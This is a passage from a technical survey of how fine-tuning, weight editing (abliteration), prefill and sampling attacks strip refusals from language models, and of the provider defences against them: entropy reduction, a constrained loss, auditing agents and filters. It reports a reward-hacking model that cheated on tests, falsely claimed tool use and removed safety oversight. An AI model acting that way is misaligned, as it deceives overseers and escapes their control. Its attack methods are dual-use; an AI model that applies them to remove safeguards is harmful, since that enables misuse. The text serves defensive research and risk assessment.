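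Each run covered either programming, health, law or car maintenance. The graders rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, except in comparison runs, where they rewarded secure code or accurate advice. Each run used 6,000 ordinary questions of the kind a customer might upload as prompts, so a check of the prompts alone would have found little wrong.

The researchers then asked the models 44 mostly unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Before training, both versions scored 0%.

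Many of the models trained on bad answers became broadly misaligned, and those without safety training were affected substantially more. Comparison models trained on good answers never became misaligned. Training collapsed in one run, in which Wang and colleagues rewarded the ordinary o3-mini for bad health advice, and the model neither scored highly nor showed any misalignment.

Safety training had made no such difference when the team used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. This fits the calculation above, in which training can only strengthen what the model already does. Safety training may therefore give a model some protection against an attacker who supplies the grader, but not against one who supplies the answers to train on.

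Wang and colleagues say that someone could poison a model through a fine-tuning service, since incorrect training data can look innocuous. Their result is less useful to an attacker who wants a capable, compliant model, because the training made the models give wrong answers. Later versions were also increasingly incoherent, so the researchers reported results for the last version below a set limit on incoherence. In the training curves they compare, supervised fine-tuning also produced misalignment in far fewer steps than reinforcement fine-tuning.

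An honest customer could cause a related problem with a carelessly designed grader. The same team studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. The model still scored 0% on the 44 questions. But it falsely claimed to have used tools it lacked, and removed safety oversight in test scenarios, more often than a version trained under a stricter grader. None of OpenAI's 13 safety categories specifically covers deception.

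### Reinforcement against supervised attacks on open models

Two studies compare reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning as ways to remove refusals from open models. In the first, *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement runs used 64 harmful prompts without answers, and the supervised runs used the same prompts with answers from an uncensored model.

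The researchers tested the models on 820 other harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only when GPT-4o mini gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness ratings.

| Average of five models | Attack success | Accuracy on three ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 8.9% | 82.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.1% | 78.5% |
| After reinforcement fine-tuning | 96.0% | 83.3% |

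Four of the models had already given such answers to between 2% and 6% of requests, and the fifth, which had no dedicated safety training, had done so for 29%. Reinforcement learning therefore had some of these answers to reinforce. Training on only ten prompts produced a success rate of 89% on Llama-3-8B, so a filter that lets through a handful of harmful prompts may not prevent the attack.

The gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks. The reinforcement runs lasted four times as many epochs. They also trained the models to score well with one AI judge, and another AI judge then scored the results, which may have favoured these models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's biases may have influenced the attack.

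They also tested whether the KL penalty would hinder the attack. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 96.9% of the time without the penalty, 94.1% with it in its usual place, and 87.2% when they subtracted it from the scores instead. The calculation with verse suggests that a provider could eventually stop the attack by strengthening the penalty, but these results give no reason to think that a mild penalty would protect refusals.

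The reinforcement runs changed the models only slightly. After the attack, the KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests was 0.03, compared with 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning. A provider that looked for attacks by measuring how much a model had changed would therefore find these harder to detect.

Training only adapters did little to weaken the reinforcement attack, which still succeeded 95% of the time but needed many more epochs. This agrees with Thinking Machines' finding that small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. The supervised attack's success rate fell to 64% with adapters, whereas TamperBench found almost no difference between adapters and full-parameter training. Liu and colleagues report only one learning rate for adapters, so their supervised attack may have been poorly tuned.

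*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning using roughly equal computing resources. It trained three open models on 4,000 harmful requests, with answers provided only in the supervised runs. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second column shows the share of StrongREJECT requests that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by a different model from the one that produced the StrongREJECT score. WMDP-evil tests specialised knowledge in openly malicious contexts.

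| Training | Unsafe answers | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 57% | 15% |
| Supervised, lowest learning rate | 30% | 88% | 57% | 30% |
| Supervised, middle rate | 66% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Supervised, highest rate | 68% | 49% | 46% | 12% |
| Reinforcement | 79% | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The supervised attacks either left most refusals in place or seriously damaged the model's mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning removed more refusals and kept general ability almost intact. The rise on WMDP-evil probably comes mostly from the model no longer refusing the questions, and does not necessarily mean it learned anything new about dangerous subjects.

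TamperBench's wider search gives reason to doubt Feng and colleagues' conclusion that supervised attacks involve a strict trade-off between harmfulness and ability. Its attacks, mostly supervised, succeeded on every model while keeping the loss of ability within a set limit. Feng and colleagues tried only three learning rates and one set of answers. Even in their own tests, the lowest rate raised Ministral-8B's share of unsafe answers to 69% with a modest loss of ability. The model's score rose by one point on GSM8K, but fell by three on a second mathematics test and by four on MMLU-Pro.

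Reinforcement learning is probably the better method for an attacker who wants to keep the model's abilities, but the evidence doesn't show how much better. Neither study attacked a closed model through a hosted service, where the provider would have screened the prompts.

### A defence that removes variety

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs differences between a model's answers. If the model gives practically the same refusal every time, the grader has nothing better to reward. Feng and colleagues built the defence TokenBuncher on this idea.

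They measure variety by entropy, which for the model's next token is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001, the entropy is only about 0.008. Feng and colleagues proved that the gradient in reinforcement learning can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the model's entropy. In this example, that limit falls by a factor of about nine.

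After Qwen2.5-7B was trained directly for low entropy on a set of harmful requests, a reinforcement learning attack still made it give unsafe answers to 42% of StrongREJECT requests, because the low entropy did not carry over to all the attacker's prompts. TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning with low entropy as the reward, so that the model trains on a wider range of its own answers. On harmless prompts, it rewards the model for staying close to its original behaviour.

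A second part, the Token Noiser, spreads a little random probability over tokens the model almost never chooses. Normally this has almost no effect, but an attack that moves probability away from the refusal also amplifies the noise, and the model starts to write nonsense.

Feng and colleagues tested the TokenBuncher defence on three models against four reinforcement learning algorithms. Without a defence, the attacked models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 86% of StrongREJECT requests. With TokenBuncher, they did so for at most 2%. With four earlier defences, designed mainly for supervised attacks, the rate was still 46% or more.

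The protection would have little effect on honest users. Across the three models, scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, and some rose. In a test of excessive refusal, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The models could still learn ordinary tasks through supervised or reinforcement training, and the protection remained in place afterward.

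The defence depends on its designers having anticipated the attacker's prompts. When they tested it with requests set in unusual scenarios, the share of unsafe answers rose to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defence's training data brought the share back below 1%. A provider can keep making such fixes only while it hosts the model itself.

An attacker can also start with supervised fine-tuning and then switch to reinforcement learning. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this made the protected model harmful again but reduced its general abilities, and a second defence made that loss larger. The same sequence is possible on a hosted service, since Google lets customers follow supervised fine-tuning of Gemini with reinforcement learning.

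These are the developers' own tests, on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Several defences that had looked strong in such tests failed when Hossain and colleagues searched for better attacks. TokenBuncher would need to withstand a similar search before a provider could rely on it.

### The same training on one's own weights

An attacker with the weights can use any grader, including an uncensored model, a fine-tuned model or a group of people. No provider reads the prompts, the grader or the model's answers during training. The attacker also decides whether to apply a KL penalty. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to find out how harmful its open gpt-oss models could become.

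The attacker can also build environments in which the model takes many steps, uses tools and sees the results. This matters most to an attacker who wants the model to carry out a long task rather than answer questions about it. The grader can reward success at the end, so the attacker doesn't need to demonstrate the steps. But the attacker has to build a realistic environment, and the model must occasionally succeed in it before it can learn from the scores.

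An attacker with the weights can run as many jobs as their hardware allows. Feng and colleagues' attacks on models with up to 8 billion parameters took less than an hour on two data-centre graphics cards. Larger models need much more hardware, and long tasks add computing time because the model has to attempt each one several times. A service such as Tinker can supply the hardware for open models.

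## Attacks that need the weights

Hosted services offer some version of every training method discussed so far. Other attacks have no full equivalent on a closed service, because they need the model's parameters, its internal states or control of the software that runs it. They fall into four groups.

| Operation | What the attacker needs | Nearest equivalent on a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Editing weights directly | The parameter values, to calculate new ones and save them | None |
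| Changing internal activations or input embeddings | The numbers that pass between layers while the model runs | None |
| Controlling how answers begin and how the model picks words | The program that chooses each token | Some APIs accept an opening or a few sampling settings |
| Unrestricted further training | The weights and the program that updates them | Training within the provider's limits and checks |

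The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider a longer list before they release a model, including pruning (deleting weights), quantization (rounding them) and merging (combining the weights of two models). These all edit the weights directly. The list also includes distillation, which trains another model on the original model's answers and doesn't need the weights, since an ordinary API can provide those answers.

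### Removing refusal by calculation

For each token it reads, a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the list has 2,880 numbers (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). One can picture the list as an arrow in a 2,880-dimensional space, where some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text or of the model's behaviour.

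In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They suppressed refusals by erasing the direction and caused them by adding it.

Erasing a direction is a projection, much as a shadow on flat ground keeps an object's length and width but loses its height. Let x be the activations and r an arrow of length 1 in the unwanted direction. The product x · r measures how far x extends along r, and the projection subtracts that part:

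x' = x − (x · r) r

If x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then x · r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so x' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). x' has no component along r, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The edit does not change anything the model encodes at right angles to r, which is why it can remove refusals and leave most other abilities intact.

Someone with the weights can build this projection into them permanently. The attacker needs no harmful answers and no training run, so limits on data, epochs or learning rate would make no difference. A customer of a closed service can't make the edit, because the provider keeps the weights secret and won't load edited ones.

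Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) identifies distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. But steering a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, so the simplification is often good enough for an attacker.

Newer models do not reliably resist this kind of editing. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. After edits based on a refusal direction, the newer model's refusal rate on harmful prompts ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Young gave every method the same limited search, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more refusals.

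Editing a model to make it comply does not necessarily make it much more useful to an attacker. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Editing against defences built for fine-tuning

Many defences for open models assume that an attacker has to train the model to make it harmful. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that a pre-trained model often already has the harmful knowledge, so they tested the defences against an attacker who skips training.

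They concentrated on two defences, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model by training it so that the gradient for harmful answers points in roughly the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary text. A step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else.

Kuo and colleagues applied both defences to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and to small Qwen and Gemma models. They then edited the weights or forced every answer to begin with the same compliant phrase. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, as judged by another model.

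| Defence | No attack | Forced opening | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

On two other sets of requests, editing the weights succeeded against SEAM at least 93% of the time. This is unsurprising, since SEAM works by spoiling gradient steps and editing doesn't use them.

TAR did better, but how much better is unclear. For one of those two sets, HarmBench, the paper gives a success rate of 33% in one place and 77% in another. TAR also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, to 47%, compared with 68% for the unprotected model. Editing itself changed the MMLU scores by no more than 1.5 points.

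Kuo and colleagues measured success in a way that somewhat favors the attacker. They made 96 edited versions of each 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as a success if any version answered it. But just ten versions, chosen for their results on separate requests, achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, Kuo and colleagues compared editing with fine-tuning and added three more defences (RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster). Without any defence, editing succeeded on 99% of requests and fine-tuning on 77%. All five defences lowered the success rate of fine-tuning, and TAR lowered it the most, by 26 percentage points. Editing still succeeded on 79–98% of requests against these defences. TAR had held editing to a 26% success rate in the first experiment, so its resistance to editing seems to depend heavily on the details of the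 set-up.

Kuo and colleagues also propose their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration is the common name for removing refusals by editing. At each step of safety training, ART edits a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that its edited copy becomes less likely to give harmful answers. On the Llama model, ART lowered the success rate of editing by 34 points, to 65%, but gave no protection against fine-tuning. With ART and TAR together, success rates were 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for editing.

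The results were similar on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. ART reduced the success rate of editing from 93% to 49%. However, the model then refused 11% of the harmless requests in the test, up from none.

TamperBench includes an example of the opposite failure. One of its five protected Llama models was trained with ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training. Young reports that training against this kind of attack cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Yet at least one attack still succeeded against TamperBench's ReFAT model, as it did for every other model in the benchmark. A developer who releases weights has to stop both editing and fine-tuning, because an attacker needs only one of them to work.

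Kuo and colleagues therefore argue that lasting protection would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself. Filtering the pre-training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is one way to attempt that.

### Changing the model's internal states as it runs

An attacker can also change the activations and leave the weights alone. For example, a program can run one layer, remove the refusal direction from its output and pass the result to the next layer. This can have the same effect as editing the weights, but only while the program keeps intervening. Customers of a closed service cannot do this because only the provider's software handles the activations.

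API customers also cannot directly set input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of a prompt. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, each with a fixed list of 2,880 numbers. An API customer sends text, and the provider's software looks up the matching lists. Someone with the weights can enter any 2,880 numbers, including combinations that match no token, and use gradients to adjust them gradually until the model complies.

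This gives the attacker many more possible inputs, but Hossain and colleagues found that the one attack of this kind in TamperBench made models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only mildly more harmful. The six attacks that fine-tuned models on harmful data had average StrongREJECT scores of 0.76 to 0.84 across all 21 models.

Access to one model's internals may also help an attacker against another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses that similar closed models share and that are harder to find through a closed service alone. Labunets and colleagues had to use a noisy loss from Google's fine-tuning service to improve their hidden instructions for Gemini. With an open model, they could have computed exact losses and gradients privately, though the resulting instructions might have worked less well on Gemini.

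### Choosing how an answer begins

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer y is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Safety training often mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with agreement once in 1,000 attempts, and then complies in 90% of those cases. It complies in about one in 1,100 attempts overall. If the attacker writes the agreeing opening for it, the model complies 90% of the time.

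Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested prefill attacks on 50 open models using 179 harmful requests. They tried 23 types of opening for the model's response, with five versions of each. On nearly all the large recent models, at least one opening worked for close to 100% of requests. On the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the attacks worked for 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

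Kuo and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they forced the same opening phrase for every request. The unprotected Llama model's rate rose from 13% to 20%. Struppek and colleagues used 115 openings per request, most of them written by another model to fit the request. The two studies also used different models and judges, but an attacker who can try many openings clearly has an advantage.

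Repeating a request helps an attacker even without a chosen opening. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without one, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once for 83% of the requests. A model that complies only 1% of the time has a 69% chance of complying at least once in 115 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹¹⁵). A customer of a closed service can repeat requests too, but the provider can see the repetition.

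The program that runs the model also sets the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. A common setting, the temperature T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a refusal has a probability of 0.99 and a compliant opening 0.01, a temperature of 2 raises the compliant opening to about 0.09. High temperatures also make the text less coherent. An attacker with the weights can also forbid particular words or change the rule partway through an answer.

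Ordinary APIs have allowed some of this. Anthropic's older developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended writing the start of Claude's answer to control its format or skip an introduction. LiteLLM is a tool that connects programs to many companies' models, and its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek and Mistral as also supporting prefilled answers.

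Anthropic has restricted the feature on at least one newer model. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, can fail if they include an opening or set the temperature. A provider that keeps these options can still filter inputs and outputs, whereas the user of an open model can switch such filters off.

### Unrestricted training: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

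On a closed service, the provider limits any training and can inspect it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could achieve without such limits. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in the dangerous fields of biology and cybersecurity.

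The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The training used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which is probably better than anything most attackers have.

They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

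For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to search the web while it worked on problems. The training data came partly from experts and included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline on those questions but remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing.

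Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of their four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

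OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's pre-training, a much milder measure than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The reduction made little visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not reduced the data.

For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player finds a hidden string by breaking into a prepared system or cracking a code. It worked step by step in a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, though the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

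After this training, the model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's. In harder tests on simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Most of its failures also came from weaknesses in general skills, such as time management and tool use, in which OpenAI had already trained it extensively. Supervised fine-tuning and more elaborate ways of running the model added no more than four points.

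### How the test affected the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The comparison with other open models also counted in favour of release. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could download. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models, and doing so would probably have made gpt-oss stand out even less.

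They warn, however, against relying on this argument alone. Even if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can still reach a dangerous level.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked for outside criticism. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations on the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

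The test probably underestimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and that further pre-training on the filtered documents might have increased the model's capabilities further. Attackers can also apply better methods to the same weights years later. OpenAI notes that it can't revoke access to a released model or add safeguards to it.

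### The comparison in 2026

The comparison with o3 is now out of date. In July 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. It has since released its GPT-5 and GPT-6 generations.

Open models have also advanced, and Hossain and colleagues estimate that they are only several months behind closed ones. The same researchers note that leading closed developers have warned that their own models may be crossing critical risk thresholds. Given that short gap, the best open models of late 2026 are much more capable than o3, and some have probably matched the general capability of the closed models that prompted those warnings.

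The finding that gpt-oss stayed below the High level doesn't show that newer open models would. In biology, much of the danger came from making a model use abilities it already had, so the same training should produce a more dangerous model when applied to a stronger one. The cybersecurity result may also be different now, because later models have had more training to overcome the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back.

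Developers of closed models can respond to rising capabilities by limiting who uses them. Since 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. A developer that publishes weights has to judge the worst case before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate it rigorously.

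## What the provider still controls during and after training

A provider that keeps a model's weights can intervene before, during, and after fine-tuning, for as long as customers use the model. It can restrict who can fine-tune the model, screen the data, limit the learning rate, alter the training process, test the resulting model, filter its output, and shut it down.

### Identity checks and job limits

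An attacker who is still looking for a method needs many attempts, and on a hosted service each attempt is a job under an account that the provider can close. Suppose the provider recognises 20% of hostile jobs and closes the account whenever it does. The chance of completing n jobs on one account is then 0.8ⁿ, which is 33% for five jobs and about 0.01% for the forty attempts that TamperBench's search program made.

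This assumes that a banned attacker can't come back, which identity checks like OpenAI's help to ensure. A daily job limit gives the provider more time to notice the attempts.

The calculation also assumes that each job carries an independent risk of detection. In practice, a detector that misses an attack once will probably miss it again, and someone copying a published attack may need only one or two jobs. These controls therefore hinder people searching for a method much more than people who already have one.

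### A loss that protects the first words

The provider also decides what the training program does with the customer's data, including the loss it minimizes. The 2024 paper "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" proposes replacing the ordinary loss with one that keeps the opening of each answer close to what the original model would write.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's probabilities changed far more for the first few tokens of an answer than for later ones. Refusal depends largely on how an answer begins, which is also why forced openings work.

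For the token in position t, let p be the probability that the model in training gives it, and q the probability that the original model gives it. The ordinary loss is −log p. The constrained loss is

−(2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × log(p/q))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β_t sets the strength of the constraint at that position. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by

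w = 2 / (1 + (p/q)^β_t)

At the start of training, p equals q, so w is 1 and the token counts as much as in ordinary training. As training makes the token more likely than it originally was, w falls, and faster where β_t is large. β_t was set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for each of the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, p/q is 10. The weight w is then about 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the second to fifth, and 0.89 for later ones. The model keeps learning the body of the customer's answers, but the way it opens them hardly changes any further.

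The researchers tried the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a small open model from Google. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

| Training data | Model | Before training | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 harmful examples | Gemma | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples with no openly harmful text | Llama | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
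| Examples with no openly harmful text | Gemma | 0% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful examples tied to a trigger, tested with the trigger | Llama | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Harmful examples tied to a trigger, tested with the trigger | Gemma | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

Honest customers would lose little performance under the constrained loss. On summaries, database queries and school mathematics, five of the six results were within two points of ordinary training. The exception was mathematics on Llama, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.7% with ordinary training but only to 37.4% with the constraint, which removed about a quarter of the improvement. The constraint also prevented accidental damage, keeping Llama's rate of harmful answers at 3.2% after training on summaries, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training.

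These attacks were not designed to defeat the constrained loss, and the researchers expected that adaptive attacks might. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier fine-tuning attacks were shallow and present deeper ones that get past protections of this kind. Hossain and colleagues focused on defences that developers build in before release, so their search over training settings doesn't show how well the constrained loss would withstand such a search.

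A provider would also have to use the original model as the reference model for every job. OpenAI lets customers start a job from a model they have already tuned. If q came from that tuned model, w would return to 1 at the start of every job and the changes could accumulate. The provider would probably also have to stop customers from writing the opening of an answer, since the constraint protects little beyond the opening.

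### Other changes to training, and who can avoid them

A provider can mix safety examples, such as refusals, into the customer's data so that fine-tuning keeps reinforcing the behaviour an attacker wants to remove. The *AsFT* experiments suggest that this works only within a narrow range of learning rates. The provider can also repair the model after fine-tuning by repeating some of its safety training or editing selected weights.

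A defence applied only during training or only after it is unlikely to be enough. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had already had safety training.

All these methods are steps in a program that the provider runs. Someone training downloaded weights, or a customer of a low-level training API that accepts any loss and any data, can use the ordinary loss, leave out the refusals and skip the repair.

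"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep", which proposed the constrained loss, also tested a defense applied before release: training Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. This reduced the success rate of attacks that force the first 40 tokens of a response from 57.0% to 4.5%, but the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

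### Tests before deployment

OpenAI tests a finished model in 13 categories, including hate, threats, propaganda, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, sensitive data and help with illegal acts. When OpenAI blocks a model, it tells the customer which categories the model failed and suggests using this feedback to decide what to change in the training data, which helps attackers as well as honest customers.

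Microsoft uses simulated conversations to test the fine-tuned model for the same four kinds of harmful content as its data check. If the model produces too much of any of them, the customer can't deploy it. An attacker whose model fails loses time and risks exposure, but Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run and names the categories that failed. These details come from Microsoft's older preview documentation, and the current test may differ.

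Such tests also block honest customers by mistake. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained to plan data analysis failed the safety test. When the customer retrained on an older dataset, with the same settings and random seed as a job that had passed, that model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

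Missed attacks are a bigger problem. A tester who uses a standard set of harmful questions may find nothing wrong with a model that complies only when the prompt resembles its training data, as GPT-4 mostly did in the tests by Murphy and colleagues. To catch this behaviour, the tester has to read the training data and work out how the attacker would prompt the model.

### An auditing agent

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, giving it instructions and tools but no special training. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, run code, and compare the original and tuned models' answers to the same prompt. It could also test a model with 330 harmful requests, either in standard form or adapted to patterns it had found in the data.

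The agent decided which tools to use and in what order. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the job counted as hostile if the score reached a chosen threshold.

The agent was tested on 13 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were trained using published attacks and five on harmless datasets. The attacks were hard to detect by screening the training data because no single example looked harmful. In one file, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged some harmless examples and none of the hostile ones.

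The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The study included more than 1,400 audits. The table shows the share of audits of hostile models that ended in detection.

| What the agent could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
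| Training data, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Training data and both models, with ten audits and a final reviewer | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The adapted test made a large difference, which supports the idea that an auditor has to prompt a model as the attacker would. When the agent had all the tools, it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

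The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate is a single false alarm. Avoiding that false alarm would have cut detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. One error in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 5%, and the 100 audits covered only five models. Using ten audits and a reviewer looks more dependable, because the detection rate hardly changes between the two columns.

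Even with a true false-positive rate of 1%, roughly 95% of the agent's alarms would be false if 100 of every 100,000 jobs were hostile. It would catch about 56 of the hostile jobs and wrongly flag about 999 honest ones. A provider could use such an agent to choose jobs for closer review, but automatically rejecting flagged jobs would mostly affect honest customers. Ordinary jobs might cause fewer false alarms than those in the study, which included difficult harmless cases by design.

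Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. A model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on insecure code written for teaching, and to one trained on a protein dataset that the agent mistook for false medical information. Egler and colleagues counted all of these as harmless because nobody had meant harm. A provider that cares about how a model behaves, regardless of what the customer intended, might still want to know about the Kashmiri and insecure-code models.

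Among the attacks, the agent did worst on a model trained on data that another, misaligned model had generated and that showed no sign of its harmful purpose. The agent also had trouble tracking a complicated pattern over a long text, and without the summary tool it tended to miss a small amount of hostile data in a large file.

An attacker who knows about the audit could write training data meant to distract or mislead the auditing agent. Egler and colleagues tried distraction without success but expect that a skilled attacker might succeed. They also expect better detection if the agent can examine a model's internals and hold longer conversations with it. A more capable agent would probably help too, since OpenAI's o3 and an older open Qwen model were both worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at drawing out hidden behaviour.

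Cost is unlikely to stop providers from auditing training jobs. An audit using the training data and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits and a review would cost somewhat more than $10.

### Filters and logs

A model that passes every test still runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can check each request. By default, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service blocks prompts and answers that exceed a severity threshold in categories such as violence and self-harm, and returns an error naming the category. Customers can configure these filters, although Ayala's case shows that some changes need Microsoft's approval. A provider worried about hostile fine-tuning could refuse to relax the filters for tuned models.

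A filter that checks each request separately can miss a harmful project split into many innocent-looking questions. A provider needs records to notice the pattern. OpenAI's Responses API, which customers can use to run tuned models, stores answers for 30 days by default. Microsoft states that the catalogue models it hosts through serverless deployments don't store prompts or outputs, though its filter can still screen both in real time. Honest customers often want this privacy, but it leaves investigators less evidence.

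### Monitors that read internal states

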